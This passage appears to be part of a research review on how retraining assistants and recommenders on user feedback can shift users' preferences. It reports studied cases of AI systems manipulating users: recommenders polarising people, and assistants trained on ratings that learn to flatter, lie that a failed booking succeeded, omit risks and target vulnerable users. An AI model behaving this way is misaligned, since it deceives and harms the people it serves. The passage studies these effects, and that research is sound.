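Recommenders that receive credit for later steps can learn to exploit drift in users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender of political content trained with Q-learning to maximise long-term engagement. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that later recommendations matching their new views would succeed more reliably. They point out that the small networks in Krueger and colleagues' experiments are unlike the deep reinforcement learning systems that newer recommenders use.

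In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) directly compared two recommenders. They trained a myopic one with a discount factor of 0 and another with a discount factor of 0.99, which made later engagement count almost fully.

In their simulation, each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. A user engages more with items closer to her preference. At each step she picks an item from a feed, then tends to shift toward preferences she expects future feeds to satisfy. She expects those feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one. Users' preferences start near 130°. Users whose preferences are around 80° or 270° choose less randomly, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them, especially at 270°.

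With random recommendations, preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted toward one of these two directions. Both trained recommenders pushed users toward the other direction, but the myopic recommender did so less strongly.

To measure the shift, Carroll and colleagues scored the items each user chose separately against her preferences at the time, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had under random recommendations. They use the last as a rough stand-in for how her preferences would have changed without a recommender. The scores below are totals for each run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

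| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The difference between the first score and either of the others measures the shift. Relative to initial preferences, it is 3.72 for the myopic recommender and 7.57 for the long-horizon one. Relative to random recommendations, it is 3.70 and 8.58. So removing all credit for later steps roughly halved the shift, and the rest occurred even though training never rewarded it. The proportion would differ with other users, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate.

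The penalty adds the second and third scores to the reward, with equal weight. A recommender then does best by showing items that the user likes now and would also have liked if it had not changed her. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender caused almost no shift, but engagement fell by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues report that the penalised recommender had by far the highest total of the three scores, 16.05 compared with 6.33 without the penalty, but this is less impressive because they trained it to maximise that total.

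The penalty was much less effective for the myopic recommender, whose shift fell only to 2.59 relative to initial preferences and 3.10 relative to random recommendations. The recommender could choose items that suited both current and earlier preferences, but it was not rewarded for keeping the user's preferences from changing later.

Carroll and colleagues also tried replacing hand-written rules for how preferences change with a neural network. They trained it on records of simulated users' past choices to estimate the users' preferences and predict how these would change under a new recommender. A penalised recommender trained on the network's predictions scored a total of 15.52 with the original simulated users, close to the 16.05 achieved by training on those users directly. The network was less accurate about an unpenalised recommender trained in the same way, estimating a total of 7.17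 when the true figure was 3.36. A developer relying on these estimates would have correctly preferred the penalised recommender but underestimated the harm from the unpenalised one.

Applying this method to real people would require varied records and a formula for how preferences lead to choices. The researchers assumed they knew the formula. Half of their records came from a recommender that showed an even mix of all content four times out of five, which gave the network plenty of information about how users change when nobody steers them. Developers of assistants are unlikely to have comparable records, and it is not obvious what an even mix of replies to a question would be.

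## Experiments that retrain language models in rounds

In the recommender simulations, feedback changed the system, which in turn changed its users. Experiments with language models have rarely included both effects. Usually, researchers retrain the model for several rounds while a fixed prompt, a frozen reward model or a simple rule stands in for the users. These experiments can show how repeated training changes a model, but they can't show how the model changes its users, because the stand-ins stay the same throughout.

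### Thumbs-up training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful advice. They repeated thumbs-up training until the simulated users' average rating stopped rising, in four settings:

| Setting | Turns | Situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | A user wants to drink, gamble or steal and hopes for support | To encourage it |
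| Political questions | 1 | A user asks about a political topic and reveals her own view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |
| Booking assistance | 2 | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk her out of it |
| Action advice | 2 | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that she is more likely to try it |

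The harmful behaviours appeared within a few iterations. The original model showed few of them, except for political agreement, which was common from the start, and some of the action advice. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to prevent it. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from learning to lie, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking instead.

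In each iteration, a second language model plays the user and rates every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treat the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rating model's instructions stay the same in every iteration. Each conversation starts with a user and a problem that the researchers generated in advance, so no user remembers an earlier version of the assistant.

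The experiment therefore keeps users fixed, and there is no comparison run in which they change. It shows that ratings from single conversations are enough to teach an assistant to flatter, mislead and encourage harm, but it provides no evidence that users drift. Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming" because they think the older term, "feedback tampering", better suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a user's values.

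In the two-turn settings, the assistant can also earn reward by influencing the user before her next rating. After the first reply in the action-advice setting, a model estimates the probability that the user takes the action, and the program randomly decides whether she does, using that probability. Taking the action is pleasant for her and tends to raise her next rating. The researchers score a conversation by its average rating and train on all its replies, so the first reply gets credit for the later rating. This creates a control incentive over the user's action, but only within that conversation.

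Williams and colleagues acknowledge that harmful actions would not reliably please real people, though an assistant might find the users who do like them. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to the training method, so the result is weak evidence about how credit over a longer period would affect behaviour.

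### A vulnerable two per cent

Many real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with a mixed population in which only some users were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

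The assistant also learned to target gameable users by a cue unrelated to vulnerability. In one variant, the gameable half of the users liked red and the other half liked blue. The assistant learned to exploit this difference faster than it had learned to exploit descriptions of users as gullible. When both kinds of user began with identical messages, the assistant had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

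How the researchers selected conversations may explain why such a small group had so much influence. If they pooled all users and picked the top sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations, a group of 2% of users could supply almost a third of the thumbs-up examples by giving the highest ratings.

Such targeting would make user shift hard to notice. With 2% gameable users, the trained model scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and average ratings would reveal little about so small a group. If the assistant's encouragement made other users more dependent on it, or attracted more people who were easy to win over, the gameable share would exceed 2% in the next round and the model would train on more conversations with gameable users. The experiment doesn't capture this growth because the researchers fixed the share.

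### Traits that grow without a judge

In each iteration the assistant trains on its own replies, which might by itself exaggerate its habits. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tests this possibility. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The researchers gave open models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism, misanthropy and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They then trained each later model in a series on text written by the previous one. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the model they had first given the trait.

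When each model imitated its predecessor's answers, traits mostly persisted or faded. Some traits did grow, but small changes to the setup could prevent this. Superstitious optimism grew in some series that began with 24 example answers, but with 26 it nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated one of the growing series ten times with new random seeds, superstitious optimism did not grow in any of them. Sycophancy grew in five of ten such repetitions, but in none when they also retrained the first model.

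Training on free-form documents, a rough stand-in for web text, amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials. When a trait grew, the text also tended to deteriorate. By the end of one series on superstitious optimism, for example, the answers were mostly lucky emoji.

The result was different with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. From the second cycle on, the preferred answer in each pair came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, which lacked the trait. When each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew under a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. The answers mostly stayed coherent, although sentences became much shorter in the mystical series.

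No person or reward model compared these answers. The researchers set a rule that the latest model always wins, which they justify by saying that users may like certain traits and drift toward what models already produce. But the experiment cannot distinguish users whose taste follows each new version from users whose taste never changes and who simply wanted more of the trait than the original model offered, because both would make these choices. It also includes only the effect of feedback on the model, not the model's effect on users, so it cannot show whether user shift adds anything.

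The researchers also left sycophancy out of the DPO runs, although they call it a natural candidate for growth. Real users might well reject the later models' clipped sentences.

### Four rounds of RLHF with a constant judge

Wolf and colleagues ran the full RLHF procedure, with a reward model, for four rounds. They studied overoptimisation, in which a policy's scores from the reward model keep rising while its scores from the judge that the reward model imitates stop rising. The judge was itself a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million, and the reward models trained on the judge's choices had 70 million in most runs. The paper's appendix relates iterated RLHF to performative prediction.

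In each round, the judge compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy trained for 6,000 steps against the new reward model.

Overoptimisation generally shrank from round to round. In the first round, policies that had moved far from their starting point received negative scores from the judge. By the fourth round, policies that restarted each round still received positive scores at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

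Training the reward model on all the choices so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Combining old reward models worked less well at the smaller size, but some ways of combining them worked almost as well with reward models of 160 million parameters. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round did not recover from early overoptimisation, and their average score from the judge did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from weights partway between the original and the previous round's gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

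Because the judge never changes, a choice from the first round is still a correct label in the fourth. With real users whose preferences shift, the pooled data would mix their earlier judgments with their current ones. Better agreement between the reward model and its raters would also be less reassuring, as with the recommender that accurately learned preferences it had changed.

### What restarting leaves in place

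The DPO experiment also favours restarting. When the weights carried over, the researchers measured the penalty relative to the latest checkpoint, which lets changes accumulate, as in the earlier equations. A restarted model must relearn the trait from its predecessor's answers, and it usually shows the trait no more strongly than its predecessor did. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* reports one exception, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, but even then the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

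But restarting from the original model doesn't undo the previous version's effect on users. The earlier equation for a developer who measures the penalty from the original model can illustrate this with invented numbers. The penalty weight is 1, users' own taste adds 0.2 to the log-odds of an agreeable answer, and exposure adds another 0.4 for each unit by which the previous version had moved.

| Round | Movement with fixed users | Movement with users who shift |
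|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The right-hand column approaches 0.33. The developer restarts from the same original weights each time, but the ratings come from people who have used the previous version. This keeps changes from accumulating in the weights, but changes in the users can still carry over through their feedback.

Restarting from the original weights each round and training only on the latest ratings would make a shift in users easier to detect, because agreement should stay nearly flat if users are fixed. If the weights carry over, agreement grows whether or not users shift, and the experimenter has to distinguish the increase with shifting users from the increase with fixed ones.

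### Fifteen versions with real people

Meta has published a long record of retraining on conversations with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed eight versions between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025. Trained annotators supplied the main reward signal by comparing replies, many of them in conversations from real traffic. Reinforcement learning optimised one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation held fixed.

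Each reward model predicted later judgements poorly. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from that month's batch, but on only 56–58% from the next three batches. When annotators chatted with the language model themselves, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61% to 50–51%, about the same as guessing.

A change in annotators' tastes could have caused this drop, but so could new prompts, new characters or replies from newer models. Nie and colleagues attribute the near-random result to a shift in the data or a harder task. The December reward model, trained on all the batches, predicted the September judgements slightly better than the September model had, which is some evidence against a reversal of taste. If annotators had come to prefer what they once rejected, fitting the new judgements should have made the old ones harder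 to predict. A gradual change that affected only new kinds of reply could still have gone unnoticed.

Overoptimisation came back late in the series. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to the reward model for user traffic, but in only 43.7% according to the one for internal traffic. In deployment, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%, and the next three versions improved engagement again. The steady improvement that Wolf and colleagues saw over four rounds may therefore not last over a longer series.

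The team measured engagement by randomly assigning users to the new or the current version for a week. This test compares two versions well, but it cannot measure how users have changed over a year. Both groups had used the same earlier versions, so any lasting effects of those versions would, on average, cancel out in the comparison.

The tests also weaken the premise that no credit passes between episodes. Nie and colleagues switched training algorithms because the new one raised engagement over the week. Even if each training reward covers only one reply, such choices can favour model versions that change what users do in later conversations, much as population-based training did for simple learners.

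### Users who shift while the weights stay fixed

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) simulates the other half of the loop, in which a model's output changes people's views. One hundred simulated people, each played by GPT-4.1-Nano, hold written opinions on a topic such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, another copy of the model reads all the opinions and issues a combined statement. The researchers have told the simulated people how far to trust it, and the people then revise their views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale.

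Here the users change, but nobody rates anything and no weights change. The adviser adapts only by reading the current opinions. How easily the users are swayed depends on the instructions and on how GPT-4.1-Nano follows them, so real people may converge at a different speed.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for traces of the full loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that offered free access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. By their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a new version of GPT. Some other measures gave weaker results, and one gave the opposite result for one switch. Over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

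A new version could also attract different people or suit different tasks, and the researchers call the evidence early-stage. What people ask about is only one part of the feedback distribution, and the data do not show whether users came to judge answers differently or whether such judgements shaped the next version.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to retrain a language model by RLHF on ratings from real or simulated users changed by earlier versions and also compare the result with a run where users stay fixed. Wei and colleagues come closest with GPT-2, but they simulate users with a formula and have no run without drift. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues with showing that repeated retraining on synthetic text, combined with feedback from deployment, can amplify a language model's preference bias. This amplification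 is a change in the model and can happen without any change in the raters.

An inexpensive first version of the experiment could extend the set-up of Williams and colleagues. Each simulated user would keep a record of her past conversations, and the rating model would read it before judging the next reply. In the comparison run, the experimenter would erase the record before every conversation. If agreement grew faster with memory than without, user shift would have sped up that growth. But the size of the effect would depend on how a language model imitates a person with a memory.

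With real people, the experimenter cannot erase anything but can recruit new participants. One possible design has three groups, with random assignment:

| Group | Between rounds | Use of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Returning users | They use the latest version for a month | To train the next version in series A |
| New users in every round | They have not yet used the assistant | To train the next version in series B |
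| Returning raters | They do not use the assistant | To measure the effect of practice at rating |

Each series would restart from the same original weights in every round and use only the latest ratings. Most participants will have used other chatbots, but random assignment should spread this experience evenly across the groups. New users in the sixth month will have been exposed to the same six months of news and rival products as returning users. A difference between series A and series B would therefore come mainly from using this assistant or from practice at rating, and the third group helps to estimate the effect of practice.

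To ensure that training credits behaviour only for its effects within the conversation, the experimenter would have to fix the training settings in advance and avoid choosing between versions based on the approval they later receive. The behaviour should also start well below its maximum.

The experimenter would also need to measure the users directly. All the groups could judge the same set of answer pairs, written before the first round, with these judgements kept out of training. Since the pairs never change, any change in the choices must come from the people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets typically contain only the prompt, the responses and a label for the preferred one. So the experimenter would need to record who made each choice, when, and after how much use of the assistant, and to follow people who drop out.

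Each series would need more than one training run, because in the imitation experiments a trait that was amplified with one random seed could fade with another. Wolf and colleagues used eight seeds for most of their designs.

The number of people needed depends on how fast preferences drift. In the earlier four-round example, the share of users who prefer agreement rises from 55% to about 61%. If each person judged one pair, the experimenter would need about 1,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level. If preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round, instead of 20%, the same test would need nearly half a million people per group. Asking each person about many pairs or running the experiment for longer would reduce these numbers.

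## Experiments on whether assistants change what people prefer

User shift can feed back into training only if using an assistant changes how people later judge responses, and the change lasts until the developer next collects ratings. Many experiments find that assistants influence people, but fewer are relevant to this feedback loop. For example, a conversation can change what a woman thinks of her sister's behaviour without changing how she judges chatbot responses. The useful questions about each trial are therefore whether beliefs or attitudes changed, whether later ratings or choices of AI responses changed, and how long any change lasted.

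### What one conversation does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. They use "sycophancy" broadly, for affirming a user's factual claims, actions or self-image. In the live experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. According to their 2025 preprint of the same title, they instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

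People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for being in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 points for willingness to make amends.

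Participants also rated the affirming replies higher, by 0.5 points in the live chat and by 0.6 and 0.9 in the imagined conflicts. This is good evidence that affirmation has an immediate advantage, though some of it may come from the reply persuading participants before they rated it. Each participant rated only the reply they had just received, and none went on to rate a different assistant's answer, so the experiments don't show whether an affirming conversation changes later ratings. Participants who received affirming replies also said they were more likely to return (by 0.6 points in the live chat), which could affect who rates the next version.

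The comparison was also between affirmation and disapproval, with no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues mention that people often read neutral replies as affirming. People's dislike of being told off may explain part of the gap.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to be objective, one to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and one left unmodified. Two hundred people discussed contested policies with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the unmodified model. On one benchmark, the unmodified model already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version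 and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one.

The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who talked to the unmodified model. Each study had about 50 people per version, so the studies could have missed modest differences.

Earlier work on writing assistants also concerns beliefs and attitudes. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that a biased writing assistant shifts people's opinions on the topic they are writing about. Qiu and colleagues cite Jakesch and colleagues (2023) on influence during co-writing, and Glickman and Sharot (2024) on bias that grows as people and AI systems interact. They caution that the evidence on these feedback loops comes from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two classes. Opinions about a policy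 also differ from opinions about what makes a good answer.

### A taste that people already have

If people already like agreement before their first conversation, that standing taste would show up equally in a fixed-user comparison. Only a growing taste, one that exposure strengthens, would make a later round of training push harder than an earlier one.

There is fairly strong evidence that people have a standing preference for affirmation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people hold short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One version affirmed users' views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who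 chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

People's taste for agreement seems to have a limit. In the study by Naveed and Fain, adding sycophancy to a model that was already agreeable did not make people prefer it more. If that result holds up in larger samples, training on a fixed taste for agreement could have made assistants roughly as sycophantic as they are now, but would do little to make them more so. Changes in users would then matter more, because sycophancy would keep growing only if people came to want more of it.

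Shapira and colleagues conjectured that people favour agreement with a mistaken belief most when they rate answers to their own prompts. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues do not support extending this to personal conflicts. Affirming answers had a smaller advantage in rated quality when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined themselves in a stranger's. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including the length of the exchange, so the comparison is only suggestive.

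### Three or four weeks of use

Researchers have to follow people over time to see whether a preference grows. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and told users things about themselves. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and rated each conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

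In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. People rated the warm and cold versions almost equally helpful, and the difference did not change significantly over the month.

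This trial comes closest to tracking how an immediate advantage changes with continued exposure, and the advantage shrank. A developer who trained on these participants' fourth-week ratings would still reward warmth, but less than one who trained on their first impressions. If the decline had continued at the same rate, the advantage would have disappeared after about twelve more sessions. But habituation may well level off before then, and new users in each round would start with the original 11-point preference.

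Participants might still have chosen a warm answer over a cold one as readily as before. They rated only the version they were using, and people may score something lower because they have come to take it for granted. Other measures in the trial point in this direction. People with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points, and after four weeks their stated desire for future AI companionship was also higher by about 6 points. The researchers describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", and classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less.

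If people who want an assistant more also use it more, they will leave more of the ratings. Attached users could then supply a larger share of the feedback, even while each of them grows a little less enthusiastic. Kirk and colleagues did not test this, because they fixed the number of sessions.

In a similar trial on agreement, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI held twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, mostly unwise things they had done or were considering. Participants found the affirming version more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it, but these ratings stayed flat or fell slightly over that time. Only the feeling of being understood increased, and it increased faster with the affirming version than with the neutral one.

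Compared with the neutral version, the affirming version also narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to take a personal problem to the AI and to friends or family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (a small standardised effect of 0.19). But this difference appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a lasting response to the assistant's manner than a preference that builds up session by session.

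Feeling understood rose among participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, but a related measure fell in the British trial by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster for warm versions of the chatbot. The trials worded their questions differently, and half of the British participants talked about politics. Warmth also differs from agreement, and people may tire of a chatbot's jokes and professed feelings sooner than of being told they are right, though neither trial compares the two directly.

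*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) tested the effect of topic by assigning people to talk to an AI daily for four weeks about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Among those who discussed personal matters, the share who would turn to an AI with a personal issue rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. It rose from 24.9% to 34.4% with free choice of topic and barely changed, from 20.2% to 19.0%, with non-personal topics. So a month of use can change what people want an AI for, and hence which prompts they send. However, the trial compares AI with human company and doesn't show which kind of AI answer people came to prefer.

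The table grades the trials on the three questions.

| Trial | Beliefs or attitudes | Later judgement of AI responses | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming or disapproving replies about a conflict, one session | Changed | Not tested | Same session |
| Four levels of sycophancy in discussion and writing, one session | No difference detected in opinions, some in confidence | Not tested | Same session |
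| Warm or cold assistant, four weeks | Changed | Warm version's advantage shrank; no test on shared responses | To the end of the trial |
| Affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, three weeks | Some changed, others did not | One rating rose, the rest flat or slightly down; no test on shared responses | To the end of the trial |
| Personal or non-personal topics, four weeks | Changed, in favour of AI for personal matters | Not tested | To day 28 |

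No trial in the table followed people for longer than a month, which is typical of the field. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), itself a three-week trial, reports that earlier trials lasted three to five weeks. A single conversation seems to have little lasting effect. Kirk and colleagues gave another 1,506 people just one session and found no significant effect on their wish for AI companionship a month later.

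### Whether people would correct the assistant

A loop that makes agreement more common could limit itself if people began to find agreement irritating or distrust it. People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than mildly sycophantic ones, with a standardised difference of 2.3, which is very large for psychology. But when Cheng and colleagues asked for general impressions, people called the affirming model objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one.

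*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects posts by ChatGPT users, some of whom complain that they cannot trust its evaluations, while others find its support therapeutic. About 1.3% of the discussions mention a loss of trust. People who post about sycophancy are not a random sample of users, so a developer cannot use this figure to estimate how many users would give lower ratings.

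Too much of a trait can also put people off without any change in their taste. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked the moderately warm version best and rated the most extreme one lower. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over half as warm as the version people liked best. Training on ratings would therefore still make such a model warmer, and would start to make it less warm only after it had passed that level.

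There is also some evidence that people's standards rise for all kinds of answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, judged unchanged models increasingly harshly between 2023 and 2024. This happened within individual raters as well as between groups who joined at different times. Only their absolute judgments changed, not their relative ones. If agreeable and critical answers both lose a point, agreement keeps the same immediate advantage. Pickier users would then lower an assistant's scores without pushing its training in any particular direction. The study is observational, and the raters may have been responding to better models elsewhere.

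### Paid annotators

The effects in the longer trials arose mainly in conversations about the participants' own affairs. Paid annotators mostly rate answers to other people's questions, so there is little reason to expect annotation work alone to produce those effects.

Assistants that annotators use outside work may also affect their ratings. Among the British adults recruited by Kirk and colleagues, a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, usually a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. If annotators resemble them, many bring habits formed with other companies' products to the job, and a developer could train its model on a shift in preferences that the model did not cause. No published study appears to have measured paid annotators' use of assistants and related it to how they rate.

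Raters can also change for reasons unrelated to using an assistant. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that raters' scores for research ideas drifted between two waves of a survey. To test whether familiarity with the procedure caused this, the researchers had 24 other people score the same seven ideas twice. Scores rose by 0.13 points, with a confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.51. The group was too small to rule out an effect of familiarity.

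### How strong the human link is

Randomised trials give good evidence that assistants change some beliefs and attitudes, and that many people like being affirmed from the start. The evidence that people's preference for a type of AI response grows with exposure is weak and mixed. In the clearest repeated measurement, the advantage of warmth shrank over time. None of these trials gives a value for the drift rate in the retraining models, and even the sign of the drift rate for agreement is uncertain.

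Observational evidence suggests that what people say they want from AI changes slowly. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 people the description of an ideal AI that each had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Seeing their own words again probably encouraged them to agree. Stated ideals are also a poor guide to ratings. Naveed and Fain point out that people name truthfulness more often than any other value they want from AI, yet participants in their own study were less satisfied with the more accurate assistant.

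The missing measurement is a blind choice among the same responses by people who had been randomly assigned to different assistants for several weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues ran both parts of this experiment, but with different people. One group used an affirming, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, and a separate group, who had not done so, chose blind among all three. If the first group had also made the blind choice at the end, the researchers could have checked whether people who had used the affirming version were more likely to choose it than people assigned to another version. A higher share would have been direct evidence of a growing taste for affirmation, and a lower share would have been evidence of habituation. With about 340 people in each condition, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54.6% to about 65%. Detecting a shift of six percentage points,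 as in the earlier four-round example, would have required a larger trial. To learn whether the change lasts into the next round, they would then have to move everyone to the same new assistant for a month and repeat the blind choice.

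## What deployed assistants show

The human trials followed at most a few thousand people for about a month. Deployed assistants have far more users and have been retrained many times, but their developers rarely publish data that would separate changes in users from everything else that changed at the same time.

### How far developers train on users' feedback

The loop can exist outside experiments only if a developer repeatedly trains its assistant on signals from users, as OpenAI does. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in about a year, each with new post-training. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that ChatGPT showed users pairs of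 replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, and engineers kept relying on the signal in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

Meta has been more cautious with thumbs-up reactions in its social chatbots. Nie and colleagues found that users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict the reaction learns to favour flattery. They used these predictions only to help rank candidate replies, not in reinforcement learning, and then trained the next version to imitate the best replies. They rebuilt this set of replies from recent traffic for every version.

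Han and colleagues put the heart reaction into the reward for Meta's general assistant. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more hearts. It also wrote "bye" in 2.8% of replies instead of 0.72%, because users often give a heart to a farewell. It asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. This is direct evidence of an immediate advantage in a real product, but the test covers only one round.

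Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its model much more often. It turns users' interactions with the current model into a reward and produces a new checkpoint about every five hours. Any drift in users' tastes would reach the model sooner, though retraining this often wouldn't make their tastes drift faster. A coding tool may also have more of Hardt's stable signal, such as whether a program runs.

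Researchers are also trying to train assistants on what users write after a reply. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified messages in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% were new attempts at a request with some feedback on the last answer, and only 1.25% were praise. One of their methods summarises a user's preferences from her past conversations and rewards replies that suit them. The reward for a single reply then depends on preferences she has shown over a long period, which earlier assistants may have helped to form. Jin and colleagues trained on fixed logs, so their experiments don't include users reacting to the new models.

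Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the content of such feedback improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes another way to train on follow-up messages and notes that few open datasets of user conversations exist.

An earlier version can influence a later one through these logs even if no user changes. Nie and colleagues trained their models to continue real conversations, which contain previous versions' replies, and models tend to copy the style of what came before. In one test, they removed all emojis from the text the reward model scored, yet the average number of emojis rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. So a habit that grows from version to version is not by itself evidence that users have come to like it.

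### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including the use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

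Adding a second reward can reverse which answer training favours while users stay exactly as they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward favours a critical answer by 0.3 points and the thumbs data favour an agreeable one by 0.5. If the thumbs data make up a share $v$ of the total, the immediate advantage of agreement is

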